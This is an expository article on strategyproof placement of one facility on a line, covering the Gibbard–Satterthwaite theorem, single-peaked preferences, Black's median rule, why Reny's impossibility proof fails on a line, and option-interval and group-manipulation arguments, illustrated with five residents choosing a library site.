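# Strategyproof location of one facility on a line: the escape from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Moulin's characterisation

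## The problem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Strategyproof facility location is the problem of placing a shared facility, such as a library or a park, when the planner has to rely on what people report about where they want it. It belongs to social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, and to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for good rules when people may misreport their preferences. The simplest version, with one facility on a line, is interesting largely because it escapes a negative result. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if people may have any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, the only rules under which nobody ever gains by lying are those that let one person decide. People's preferences have more structure on a line, so many other rules also have this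 property, and in 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which ones.

### Five residents and a library

Five residents live on a street that runs from 0 to 100. Their homes are at 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90. The town council will build one library somewhere on the street, and each resident would like it at their own home. The council does not know where the residents live, so it has to ask.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, set up the problem in much the same way, with houses on a street and a grocery store or public library to place. In another of their examples, the line is a scale of income tax rates from 0% to 50%, and a person's "home" is the rate they favour.

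There are no payments, so the resident at 90 gets no compensation for a long walk and nobody can bid for the site next door. Payments are often unethical, as in political decisions, or illegal, as in organ donation. Procaccia and Tennenholtz take both examples from Schummer and Vohra's *Mechanism Design without Money* (2007).

The library is also uncapacitated, meaning it can serve any number of people, so a resident cares only about where it stands. If it had room for only three readers, the best site for the resident at 60 would depend on where the others lived.

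An obvious rule is to put the library at the average of the five reports. Honest reports add up to 210, so the library goes to 42, which is 18 away from the resident at 60. If that resident reports 100 instead, the sum rises to 250, the library moves to 50, and the distance falls to 10.

The others can lie in a similar way. The resident at 90 can report 100 and pull the library up to 44, and the residents at 10, 20 and 30 can each report 0 and pull it down to 40, 38 or 36. If all five lie this way, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, the library lands at 40, and no one can do better by changing their report. From these reports the council learns only who wants the library further up the street and who wants it further down.

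Choosing the midpoint between the two outermost homes minimizes the longest walk but has the same defect. In the example the midpoint is 50, and the resident at 90 can move it to 55 by reporting 100.

### Preferences and rules

A person's peak is the point on the line that they like best; here it is their home. A preference is single-peaked if it has one peak and, on each side of the peak, points further away are worse. In the notation of Weymark (2011), *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, a person with peak *p* prefers *x* to *y* whenever *y* < *x* < *p* or *p* < *x* < *y*.

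So the resident at 30 prefers 40 to 50, and 20 to 10. The definition doesn't restrict how a resident ranks points on opposite sides of the peak. If a busy road crosses the street at 25, this resident may well prefer a library at 45 to one at 20, and the preference is still single-peaked.

Distance cost is the special case of single-peaked preferences in which a person's loss is the distance to the facility, |*y* − *p*| for a library at *y*. Equal distances left and right are then equally bad, so the resident at 30 prefers 20 to 45. Procaccia and Tennenholtz assume distance costs throughout, while Moulin and Weymark work with all single-peaked preferences.

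Even the wider class, the single-peaked rankings, is a small share of all possible rankings when there are many sites. With three sites in a row, four of the six rankings without ties are single-peaked, and the other two put the middle site last. With ten sites, 512 of 3,628,800 are single-peaked.

A rule is a function that maps everyone's reports to one location. A rule may use each person's whole preference, though the average uses only the reported peaks. The range of a rule is the set of locations it can return.

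A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by a false report, whatever the others report. With distance costs, write *f*(*p*, *q*) for the location when one resident reports *p* and the others report *q*. Strategyproofness then requires

|*f*(*p*, *q*) − *p*| ≤ |*f*(*r*, *q*) − *p*|

for every true peak *p*, every lie *r* and every *q*. This is a demanding standard, since a single profitable lie in a single situation is enough to break it. The reward is that a resident under such a rule need not guess what the neighbours will do. Honesty is a best reply to anything.

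A rule is onto if every point on the line is the outcome for some set of reports. It is efficient if it never chooses a point when another would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. On a line, a rule is efficient exactly when it always places the library between the lowest and highest peaks. In the example, a library at 95 would be inefficient because all five residents would gain from a move to 90. A library at 42 is efficient because any move would hurt either the resident at 10 or the resident at 90. Every efficient rule is onto, because if all five residents report the same point, the rule must choose it.

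A rule is anonymous if the outcome depends on the reports and not on who made them, so swapping two residents' reports does not change the outcome. A rule is dictatorial if the outcome is always one particular person's best point. This must be the same person whatever the reports, since under most rules someone will happen to get their best point.

| Rule | Library in the example | Strategyproof | Onto | Efficient | Anonymous |
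|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the reports | 42 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Always build at 50 | 50 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Majority vote between 25 and 75 | 25 | yes | no | no | yes |
| The person who lives at 60 decides | 60 | yes | yes | yes | no |

### The theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to two or more people choosing from a set of outcomes, which need not lie on a line. Each person reports a ranking of all the outcomes, and any ranking is allowed. A rule then selects one outcome for every combination of rankings, without lotteries or payments. If the rule is strategyproof and has at least three outcomes in its range, it is dictatorial, meaning that it always selects the same person's favourite outcome in the range.

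Many textbooks require the rule to be onto instead of counting the outcomes in its range. Salles adopts that version in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* and notes that its only purpose is to keep the statement simple.

An example shows the kind of lie that the theorem makes unavoidable. Three people choose between a western, a middle and an eastern site by casting one vote each, and a tie goes to the western site. Ann ranks them west, middle, east. Bob ranks them middle, east, west, and Cleo east, west, middle. If everyone votes honestly, the sites tie and the western site, Bob's last choice, wins. If Bob votes for the eastern site instead, it wins by two votes to one, which he prefers.

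Changing this rule, for instance by breaking ties differently, would still leave some opportunity for manipulation unless the new rule were a dictatorship. How often people could use that opportunity is a separate question. Vlek (2009) points out in *Allan Gibbard* that a manipulable rule is one that offers no guarantee against manipulation, and that voters may lack the knowledge or the wish to exploit it.

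Every condition in the theorem is needed. With only two outcomes, for example, majority voting is strategyproof, because nobody gains by voting for the outcome they like less. But two outcomes are rarely enough. If everyone on the street lives at 50, a vote between 25 and 75 puts the facility 25 units away from all of them.

Randomisation is another way to escape the theorem. The council could draw one resident's name from a hat and build at that person's door, which would give every resident an equal chance and no reason to lie. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) therefore restricts its result to systems "in which chance plays no role".

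Payments can also remove the incentive to lie. Procaccia and Tennenholtz observe that the midpoint becomes strategyproof if each resident pays the distance by which their own report shifts it. In the example, the midpoint would be 35 without the resident at 90 and is 50 with them, so they pay 15 on top of a distance of 40, a total of 55. Reporting 100 would cut the distance to 35 but raise the payment to 20, leaving the total unchanged.

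The remaining condition, that every ranking is admissible, is the one that gives way on a street.

### From conjecture to proof

The philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson stated the conjecture almost in passing in *Stability in voting* (1961), which is mainly about when a majority game, in which any majority can force the result, has a stable outcome. They remarked that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" under which a voter can never gain by voting insincerely. They proved something close to this for majority games only, and the general claim stayed open for more than a decade.

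Gibbard settled it in 1973 with a broader theorem about what Gibbard called game forms. A game form is any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome, whether or not those actions are rankings. Gibbard showed that if each player always has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and at least three outcomes are possible, then one player is a dictator. So a council could not avoid the result by asking for essays or holding several rounds of bargaining, as long as the residents' preferences were unrestricted.

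Satterthwaite, an economist who finished a doctorate at Wisconsin in 1973, reached the voting theorem independently. *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* circulated as a discussion paper (Satterthwaite, 1974) and came out in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1975, the date most later writers give.

The theorem is closely related to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, notes that Arrow asked for a ranking of all the alternatives, while a group often needs only to select one. Gibbard showed that selecting one is no easier, because his proof builds a group ranking from any strategyproof rule and then applies Arrow's theorem to that ranking.

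### Black's median

The five reports on the street, in order, are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, so the median, or middle report, is 30. If the council builds at the median, the resident at 60, who gained under the average by reporting 100, gains nothing by doing so, because the middle report is still 30. The same holds for every resident and every set of homes, because a false report either leaves the median unchanged or moves it farther from that resident's home.

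No resident is a dictator either. The library goes to 30, which is one resident's peak, but if that resident's peak were 80, the sorted reports would be 10, 20, 60, 80 and 90 and the library would go to 60. The rule is also onto, efficient and anonymous, so it would have a "yes" in every column of the table above.

The median result is much older than the theorem it seems to contradict. The Scottish economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, in work on how committees decide. He considered motions that can be arranged along a line, such as proposals for the school-leaving age, and looked for the one that would beat each of the others in a majority vote.

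When the number of members is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, the median peak beats every other motion in a majority vote. On the street, in a vote between 30 and 42, the residents at 10, 20 and 30 prefer 30 because 42 is further away on the same side, and they are three of the five. In a vote between 30 and 25, the residents at 30, 60 and 90 form the majority for 30. With an even number of members, the two middle peaks can tie, and Black let the chair decide between them.

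Without single peaks there may be no such motion. In the vote between Ann, Bob and Cleo, one majority prefers west to middle, another middle to east, and a third east to west, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Only Cleo's preference is not single-peaked on that line, because she ranks the middle site last. By ruling out such preferences, Black also avoided Arrow's theorem, three years before Arrow published it. Aldrich explains in *Duncan Black* that the theorem requires a method to handle every possible set of preferences, and Black's method does not have to.

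It is less clear how far Black was thinking about lying. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, notes that the 1948 paper treats it as reasonable that members vote as they really feel, and that manipulation was not yet the issue. Yet Vlek also lists among the paper's consequences that no member or group of members could get a motion they liked better by voting differently. On this basis, Weymark credits Black with showing that the median is strategyproof, as do Alcalde–Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2023), in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*.

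Black's median does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem assumes that a resident might rank 90 first, 0 second and 50 last, and nobody with a single-peaked preference does. Not every restriction on preferences is enough to escape the theorem, and neither is having infinitely many points on the street, even though the usual statement of the theorem assumes a finite list. Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, proved a version for infinitely many outcomes in which preferences have to be continuous, meaning roughly that a person cannot feel very differently about two sites that are almost in the same place. Continuity excludes a great many rankings, but a strategyproof rule with three or more outcomes in its range must still be dictatorial.

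## Where the impossibility proof fails on a line

Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, gave a short proof of the impossibility. On a street with three sites, the proof fails at the step that requires a ranking nobody with single-peaked preferences can have.

### Reny's proof

The proof first shows that any strategyproof and onto rule has two properties. The first is monotonicity. If the rule selects *a*, and people then change their rankings but nobody moves *a* below an option they had ranked it above, the rule still selects *a*.

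Suppose one person makes such a change and the outcome moves from *a* to *b*. This person must have ranked *a* above *b* at the start, or they would have gained by falsely reporting the new ranking. Since *a* has not fallen, the new ranking also has *a* above *b*. But then someone whose true ranking is the new one could report the old one and get *a* instead of *b*, which strategyproofness rules out. So the outcome cannot move. Changing rankings one person at a time extends the result to everybody.

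The second property is unanimity, which means that if everyone ranks *a* first, the rule selects *a*. Because the rule is onto, some set of reports must produce *a*, and moving *a* to the top of every ranking does not change the outcome. Reny calls this property Pareto efficiency, but it is weaker than efficiency as defined earlier.

Neither argument depends on which rankings people may have, so both properties hold on a street too.

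Reny then looks for a pivotal person. Initially everyone ranks *a* first and *b* last, so the outcome is *a*. Reny raises *b* one place at a time to the top of the first person's ranking, then does the same for the second person, and so on. At the end everyone ranks *b* first, so the outcome is *b*. By monotonicity, the outcome can only have changed when *b* passed *a* in somebody's ranking, and that person is pivotal.

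So far, this person's report decides only between two options, and only for one particular set of reports by the others. The rest of the proof makes the other people's rankings as unfavourable to *a* as possible and shows that *a* still wins. With three options, and with *bca* meaning "*b* first, *c* second, *a* last", the stages are as follows.

| Stage | People before the pivotal person | Pivotal person | People after | Outcome |
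|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Just before the switch | *bac* | *abc* | *acb* | *a* |
| 2. Just after the switch | *bac* | *bac* | *acb* | *b* |
| 3. The others move *a* down | *bca* | *abc* | *cab* | *a* |
| 4. *c* moves above *b* | *cba* | *acb* | *cab* | *a* |
| 5. The people after swap *a* and *b* | *cba* | *acb* | *cba* | *a* |

Stage 3 starts from stage 2, and the others move *a* down. The outcome stays *b*, because *b* has not fallen relative to any other option. The pivotal person then swaps *a* and *b*. The outcome must now be *a* or *b*, since the swap does not affect any third option. If it were *b*, it would stay *b* when the others moved *a* back up. But that restores stage 1, where the outcome is *a*, so the outcome after the swap must be *a*.

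Stage 4 does not change how anyone compares *a* with the other options, so the outcome remains *a*. At stage 5 the outcome must again be *a* or *b*. But everyone now ranks *c* above *b*, so if the rule selected *b*, it would still select *b* after *c* rose to the top of every ranking, which would violate unanimity.

At stage 5, everyone except the pivotal person ranks *a* last, and *a* still wins. In any other reports where the pivotal person ranks *a* first, everyone ranks *a* at least as high as at stage 5, so by monotonicity *a* wins there too. The pivotal person can therefore force *a*. The same argument shows that every option has someone who can force it. This must be the same person for every option, the dictator, because two people who could force different options might try to do so at once.

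### Three sites on a street

Let the options be three sites *x*, *y* and *z*, in that order from west to east. The single-peaked rankings are *xyz*, *yxz*, *yzx* and *zyx*, and the forbidden ones are *xzy* and *zxy*.

The impossibility proof looks for a person who is pivotal between *x* and *z*. It starts with everyone ranking *xyz* and raises *z* one place at a time, first to *xzy* and then to *zxy*, but neither ranking is admissible on a line. A resident who changes from *xyz* to *zyx* by admissible steps has to go through *yxz* and *yzx*, with *y* on top, and by then the rule may have selected *y*. Under the median, for example, if one neighbour reports *x* and another *z*, the third resident's change moves the library from *x* to *y* and then to *z*, so the choice is never just between *x* and *z*.

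The search for a pivotal person succeeds for *y* and *z*. Everyone starts with *yxz*, and *z* can move up through *yzx* to *zyx* without leaving the admissible set. With three people and the median rule, the second person is pivotal, because the library moves to *z* once two of the three peaks are there. But Stage 3 requires the first person, who ranks *z* first, to put *y* last, and the resulting ranking, *zxy*, is not admissible.

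Under some rules, such as building at the easternmost reported peak, the first person is pivotal, so nobody comes before them. The proof then works until stage 5, which requires everyone else to have the ranking *xzy*.

Either way, the proof fails for the same reason. To show that someone can force *y*, it must have the others rank *y* last, but nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle site last. Under the median rule, nobody can force *y*. If two people live at *x* and a third lives at *y*, the library goes to *x*.

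The argument can work for an end site. Suppose the rule builds at the westernmost reported peak, and everyone moves from *xyz* to *yxz* in turn. The library stays at *x* until the last person moves, so the last person is pivotal. Because nobody moves after them, the rest of the argument doesn't need the forbidden rankings, and it correctly shows that this person can force *x*. Everyone else can force *x* too, but nobody can force *y* or *z*. The final step of Reny's proof fails because it needs, for each option, someone who can force it.

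### What a forbidden ranking does

Suppose that one resident holds *xzy*, perhaps because they live at *x* and a ferry runs from there to *z* without stopping at *y*. The other two residents have their peaks at *y* and *z*. The median of *x*, *y* and *z* is *y*, the first resident's last choice. If that resident reports *z* instead of *x*, the median moves to *z*, their second choice. A resident with the ranking *xyz* would lose by making the same false report, because it would move the median from their second choice to their last.

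Another proof of the theorem uses the same ranking. Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between Manipulability and Dictatorial Power*, first shows that a strategyproof and onto rule must be efficient and tops-only, meaning that its outcome depends only on each person's favourite. Suppose that someone who is not getting their favourite can change the outcome from *u* to *v*. If this person's ranking is replaced by one with the same favourite but with *v* above *u*, the outcome is still *u*, because the favourites have not changed, and the person now gains by lying. So under a strategyproof and onto rule, people who miss their favourite can never affect the outcome, and Bonifacio shows that the only such rules are dictatorships.

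On a street the new ranking may not exist. If *y* lies between *x* and *z*, someone whose favourite is *x* always prefers *y* to *z*, so letting them move the library from *y* to *z* does no harm. The argument still works when *y* and *z* lie on opposite sides of *x*, because single-peakedness then allows either order. A strategyproof tops-only rule therefore cannot let anyone move the outcome from one side of their peak to the other.

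Adding *xzy* to the four single-peaked rankings makes the median rule manipulable but does not yet force dictatorship, because the westernmost-peak rule is still strategyproof. Residents who favour *x* always get it, however they rank the other two sites. Those who favour *z* must still have the ranking *zyx*, and a false report from them can only move the library further west, which they like less, or leave it where it is.

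If *zxy* is also admissible, all six rankings are allowed and the theorem applies. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999) proved in *Dictatorial Domains* that, with three options, leaving out any one of the six rankings makes some non-dictatorial rule strategyproof. If *zxy* is the missing ranking, anyone who ranks *z* first ranks *y* second. Their rule then lets Ann decide, except that when her favourite is *z*, Bob chooses between *z* and *y*. Ann gets her first or second choice, and when she gets her second, no other report would have got her the first. Bob has a say only when Ann's favourite is *z*, so the rule comes close to a dictatorship.

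### Restricting the reports

Single-peaked preferences are not enough to prevent manipulation if people can submit any ranking they like. *Strategy-proofness and single-peakedness* (Blin and Satterthwaite, 1976) is an early reference on this point.

Three residents have the true rankings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zyx*, all single-peaked. The council compares the sites two at a time by majority vote, and *y* beats both others. Suppose the resident with *zyx* reports *zxy* instead. The reports then match the rankings of Ann, Bob and Cleo, so the majority preferences form a cycle and the council needs a fallback. If the fallback is to build at the easternmost site, the resident who lied gets *z*, their first choice, instead of *y*, their second.

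A council can avoid the problem by asking each resident for a single point, because residents then cannot submit a forbidden ranking. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, give an example from public finance. Each citizen names a level of some public good, the government provides the median level, and everyone pays an equal share of the cost. Under standard assumptions about tastes, preferences over levels are then single-peaked. Dasgupta and Maskin doubt that anyone could know in advance how voters' rankings are restricted in a presidential election, where people can rank the candidates in any order.

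For such cases they add a fallback to majority rule. If no candidate beats all the others, the winner is drawn at random from the smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it. They prove that voters whose true rankings cannot form a cycle then cannot gain by lying, even if they can report any ranking. But the proof depends on a lenient test, under which a lie that leads to a lottery counts as unprofitable if any possible result is worse than the honest outcome. In the example, the resident with *zyx* would, by lying, exchange a certain *y* for an equal chance of each site. Someone who badly wanted *z* and cared little about the difference between *x* and *y* would take that chance.

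### How much restriction is enough

Other ways to escape the theorem are to offer only two options, charge people, or leave something to chance. However, Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* that a strategyproof lottery whose outcomes are always efficient amounts to picking a dictator at random.

Reny's proof raises an option in a ranking "one position at a time", which makes no sense when there are infinitely many points between any two. Barberà and Peleg instead proved the theorem for infinitely many outcomes by looking at the outcomes one person can still bring about once the others have reported.

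Aswal and colleagues apply this method to two people and three options. They assume that, for any two of the options, some admissible ranking puts one first and the other second, and another does the reverse. Whatever one person reports, the other can then bring about either just one of the options or all three. On a street, the other person may be able to bring about exactly two. Suppose the council builds at the median of two reported peaks and a fixed extra vote for the middle site, *y*. If Ann reports *x*, Bob can bring about *x* or *y* but not *z*. To rule out such a case, the proof uses the ranking *xzy* for Ann and *zyx* for Bob. The outcome is *y*, and Ann gains by reporting *z*, because *z* is chosen when both report it. This argument again needs a ranking that puts the middle site last.

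With more than three options, the impossibility can hold even when many rankings are inadmissible. Aswal and colleagues call two options connected if each can be ranked first with the other second. A set of rankings is linked if the options can be ordered so that the second is connected to the first and every later option is connected to at least two earlier ones. On a linked set, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is dictatorial.

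For *M* options, a linked set of 4*M* − 6 well-chosen rankings is enough for the impossibility to hold. With ten sites that is 34 rankings, yet the median rule is strategyproof and not dictatorial on all 512 single-peaked rankings of the same sites. Which rankings are allowed therefore matters more than how many. A linked set needs at least three sites that are all connected to one another, and on a street only neighbouring sites are connected, so no such triple exists.

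The minimum can be smaller than 4*M* − 6. For four options the formula gives ten rankings, but *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025) describes a set of eight that forces dictatorship. The options lie on a circle, and each ranking starts at one of them and goes round in one direction or the other. Eight is the fewest possible when all four options can be favourites, because each needs at least two different runners-up. If one option always had the same runner-up, the rule in which Ann decides and Bob sometimes chooses would be available.

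Panda and colleagues also find that dictatorship returns if some people may have single-peaked rankings and others single-dipped ones, in which one site is worst and sites improve with distance from it. With ten sites, the two kinds total only 1,022 rankings. There is still no complete description of the sets of rankings that force dictatorship.

Converse results assume that a well-behaved rule exists and derive what people's preferences must be like. Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, study sets of rankings that contain two exact opposites and satisfy two technical conditions. Within this class, a well-behaved, non-dictatorial rule exists exactly when some option has the same runner-up in every ranking that puts it first. Single-peaked rankings meet this condition because anyone whose favourite is the last site on the street must rank the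 neighbouring site second.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good rule. Chatterji and Zeng imagine a railway that runs from one suburb to another through a city. A metro joins all the central stations, so residents may rank them in almost any order. With two voters, every strategyproof tops-only rule makes one of them a dictator over the central stretch. If the set of rankings also forces every strategyproof rule to be tops-only, a rule that treats voters alike exists only when the rankings are single-peaked.

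If the rule must also treat all options alike, the condition becomes simpler. Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule is strategyproof, even against groups, exactly when the admissible rankings contain no cycle such as *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy*. They add familiar requirements, including that dropping a losing candidate should not change the winner, and prove that only majority rule can meet them all.

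The six rankings of three sites form two such cycles, the other being *xzy*, *zyx* and *yxz*. Avoiding both means removing at least one ranking from each, which leaves at most four. The single-peaked set has four, and adding *xzy* completes the second cycle. The westernmost-peak rule remains strategyproof when *xzy* is added only because it favours western sites over eastern ones.

Conditions other than single-peakedness can also prevent cycles. Dasgupta and Maskin mention candidates whom voters rank first or last but never in the middle, as seems to have happened with Donald Trump in 2016. Another condition is single-crossing, which requires that the rankings can be ordered so that, for any two sites, everyone who prefers the western one comes before everyone who prefers the eastern one. The set *xyz*, *xzy*, *zxy*, *zyx* meets this condition and includes both rankings that single-peakedness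 forbids, although *y* is then nobody's favourite. *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing* (2009) shows that on the largest sets of this kind, the anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof rules are again medians of the reported favourites and some fixed votes.

Chatterji and Massó (2018), in *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness*, derive an order on the options from the rule itself instead of assuming a line. They start with a strategyproof rule that is anonymous, unanimous and tops-only, for an even number of people, and require the set of preferences to be varied enough. One option is above another in their order if the rule selects it when half the people favour each. Any two options have a lowest option at or above both, and the rule selects that option when people split evenly between the two. Strategyproofness then forces preferences to follow this order in a looser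 form of single-peakedness.

The street from 0 to 100 shows how much looser the condition is. Suppose there are two residents, and the council builds the library at the median of their reports and a fixed vote at 50. For the rule to be safe, a resident at 30 must never like the library more as it moves from 30 to 50, and must not prefer any point beyond 50 to 50 itself. Their ranking of the points between 0 and 30 doesn't matter, so they may prefer 5 to 25.

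If the fixed vote is at 0, the council builds at the lower of the two peaks, and the rule stays strategyproof however residents rank the places east of their homes. This is why the westernmost-peak rule remained strategyproof with the ferry passenger. In *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999) identified the largest set of preferences that keeps each rule in a broader family of medians strategyproof. They found that this set depends on how the rule distributes power among the people.

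The tops-only condition matters here. Chatterji and Massó give a set of five admissible rankings of four options that has no single-peaked structure, yet allows an anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof rule. Two of the rankings put *z* first, and when one person favours *x* and the other favours *z*, the outcome depends on which of those two rankings the second person reports.

Each fixed vote on the street has a different set of safe preferences. Chatterji and Massó note that the preferences common to all these sets are exactly the single-peaked ones, which are therefore safe whichever fixed vote the median includes. A council that knows where its fixed vote will be can also allow some residents whose preferences are not single-peaked.

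## Why a median cannot be manipulated

The impossibility proof fails on a line, but that alone does not show that any particular rule is strategyproof. A short counting argument shows that the median is.

The five reports are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, so the library goes at the median, 30. Each resident's home is either at the library or to one side of it. The resident at 30 already has the best possible site and cannot gain by lying.

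The resident at 60 would like the library further up the street. But three other residents report 10, 20 and 30, so three of the five reports are at or below 30 and the median cannot exceed 30, whatever the resident at 60 reports. Any report from 30 to 100 leaves the library at 30. A report of 25 moves it to 25, and a report of 15 moves it to 20, both further from the resident's home.

The same argument applies in reverse to the resident at 10. The reports of 30, 60 and 90 keep the median at 30 or above, so no report from this resident can move the library below 30, and a report of 45 would move it up to 45.

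The same counting argument works for any odd number of people, say 2*k* + 1. If someone truthfully reports a peak above the median *m*, at least *k* + 1 of the other reports are at or below *m*. The median therefore stays at or below *m* whatever this person reports. Since their preference is single-peaked, they prefer *m* to every point below it, so they cannot gain by lying. This holds even if the other residents lie. For example, the resident at 60 cannot gain by lying even if the reports of 10, 20 and 30 are all false.

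### The option interval

Once the others have reported, a resident can place the library only within a certain part of the line, called the resident's option interval. Under the median rule, the ends of this interval are the two middle reports of the other people. For the resident at 30, the other reports are 10, 20, 60 and 90, so the option interval runs from 20 to 60. Any report below 20 puts the library at 20, any report above 60 puts it at 60, and any report in between puts it at the reported point.

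| Home | Others' reports | Option interval | Point nearest home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20, 30, 60, 90 | 30 to 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 10, 30, 60, 90 | 30 to 60 | 30 |
| 30 | 10, 20, 60, 90 | 20 to 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 10, 20, 30, 90 | 20 to 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 10, 20, 30, 60 | 20 to 30 | 30 |

In every row, an honest report puts the facility at the point of the interval nearest to the resident's home. Any rule that works like this for everyone is strategyproof, because a resident's report cannot change the interval and an honest report gives the resident the best point in it.

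The converse holds for every strategyproof rule. If an honest report did not lead to the best outcome within a person's reach, a report that did would be a profitable lie. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) states this equivalence for procedures that assign applicants to institutions. It proposes explaining such procedures to applicants through their menus, because one sentence is then enough to explain why honesty is best. The council could likewise tell the resident at 30 that the neighbours' reports allow any site from 20 to 60, and that it will build at whichever of these is closest to the address the resident gives.

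The average also leaves each resident an interval of possible locations that their own report cannot alter, but an honest report may not lead to the best point in it. For the resident at 30, the interval runs from 36 to 56. The best point is 36, but reporting 30 honestly puts the facility at 42, and the resident has to report 0 to get 36.

It matters too that the reachable sites form an interval without gaps. On an interval from *a* to *b*, the best point for someone with peak *p* is *p* itself if it lies inside and the nearer end if it does not. Weymark writes this point as

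med{*p*, *a*, *b*} = min{*b*, max{*p*, *a*}},

which for the resident at 30 is the median of 30, 20 and 60. The council therefore needs to know only the peak. If the resident could bring about 20 or 60 but nothing in between, the peak would not settle the matter, because a busy road between 20 and 30 might make 60 the better site.

Barberà and Peleg based their proof of the impossibility theorem on option sets. Weymark traces the study of these sets to work between 1980 and 1983 by Laffond, by Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, and by Barberà.

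### Uncompromising rules

A resident on one side of the median cannot move it by exaggerating. The resident at 90 has the same effect by reporting 31, 90 or 100. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, call a rule uncompromising if a person whose peak lies on one side of the outcome cannot change the outcome by reporting any other point on that side, or the outcome itself. The name refers to the fact that such a rule, unlike the average, does not split the difference between people's positions.

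Every uncompromising rule is strategyproof because it gives each person an option interval. We can find this interval by holding everyone else's reports fixed and varying that person's.

If some report leads to an outcome *a* above it, then every report from the bottom of the street up to *a* must also lead to *a*. There can be only one such point, because if *a* and a higher point *a*′ both had this property, the report *a* would lead to both. Similarly, if some report leads to an outcome *b* below it, every report from *b* upwards leads to *b*, and *b* cannot be lower than *a*. Any remaining report leads to the point it names.

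As a voter's report moves up the street, the library stays at *a*, then follows the report, then stops at *b*. An honest report therefore always puts the library at the point of the interval from *a* to *b* nearest the voter's preferred location. The interval may lack either end, and for a dictator it lacks both, so it is the whole street.

Border and Jordan picture the voters standing along a line, with one of them holding the chosen point. The point moves only when its holder moves, and when the holder reaches the next voter, that voter takes it over. The resident at 30 can carry the library up to 60, where the resident there takes it, or down to 20. Under rules with phantoms, which are fixed points counted as extra votes, a phantom can also take it over.

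The converse also holds if the rule uses only the reported peaks and must be strategyproof for every single-peaked preference. Suppose a resident with peak 30 faces an outcome of 50. No lie can lower the outcome to 40, because the resident would gain. Nor can a lie lower it to 20, because a strategyproof rule that uses only peaks lets nobody move the outcome from one side of their peak to the other. So no lie can lower the outcome.

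Now suppose the resident falsely reports 45 and this raises the outcome to 55. Someone who really lives at 45 could then gain by reporting 30, which would bring the outcome back to 50. So a report on the same side of the outcome cannot raise it either. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) build their analysis on this equivalence in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. It can fail when preferences depend only on distance from the peak, because some strategyproof rules then make the outcome jump over a person's peak.

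Jennings and colleagues also derive two consequences, which are easy to see because the library stands still, then follows the report, then stands still again. First, the library never moves in the opposite direction to a report, so if a resident raises their report, the library moves up or stays put. Second, the library never moves further than the report does. If the resident at 30 reports 50, the library also moves by 20. If they report 80, the report moves by 50 but the library moves by only 30, because it stops at 60.

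The second consequence is that honest mistakes have a limited effect. If all five residents misstate their address by up to 5, changing the reports one at a time shows that the library moves by no more than 25. For the median, the true limit is 5. The three reports that were at or below 30 are still at or below 35, and the three that were at or above 30 are still at or above 25, so the median lies between 25 and 35. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) proves a general bound, which implies that no continuous strategyproof rule on a line moves the outcome further than the largest change in any one report.

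The average has both of these properties and can still be manipulated, so they are not enough to make a rule safe. When one person's report changes, the average moves in the same direction by a fifth as much. Under an uncompromising rule, the library either follows a report fully or ignores it. The switch between the two creates a corner, where the rule is not differentiable. Border and Jordan prove that the only differentiable uncompromising rules are dictatorships and rules that always choose the same point. Without a corner, the library must follow a given person's report everywhere or nowhere, and it cannot follow two people whose reports move in opposite directions.

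### Lying in groups

A rule is group strategyproof if no group of people can misreport together so that all of them gain. Some rules prevent any one person from gaining by lying but are not group strategyproof. The median is group strategyproof.

No group can gain by misreporting to move the library from 30. The residents at 10, 20 and 30 would all lose from a move up, so none of them would join a group seeking one, and their three reports would stay the same. With three of the five reports at or below 30, the median cannot rise above 30. A move down fails in the same way, because the residents at 30, 60 and 90 would lose from it.

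A similar argument covers every uncompromising rule. Suppose all the members of a group would gain if the library moved up, so they all live above it. Suppose also that they switch to their false reports one at a time. The first member's lie either leaves the library in place or moves it down. The second member therefore still lives above it, so their lie also leaves it in place or moves it down, and so on through the group. At the end the library is where it started or lower, so no member has gained.

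If preferences are single-peaked, a rule that uses only the peaks and is safe against manipulation by individuals is also safe against manipulation by groups. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits this result to Moulin. Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that any rule that builds at the report with a fixed rank, such as the lowest or the second lowest, is safe against groups.

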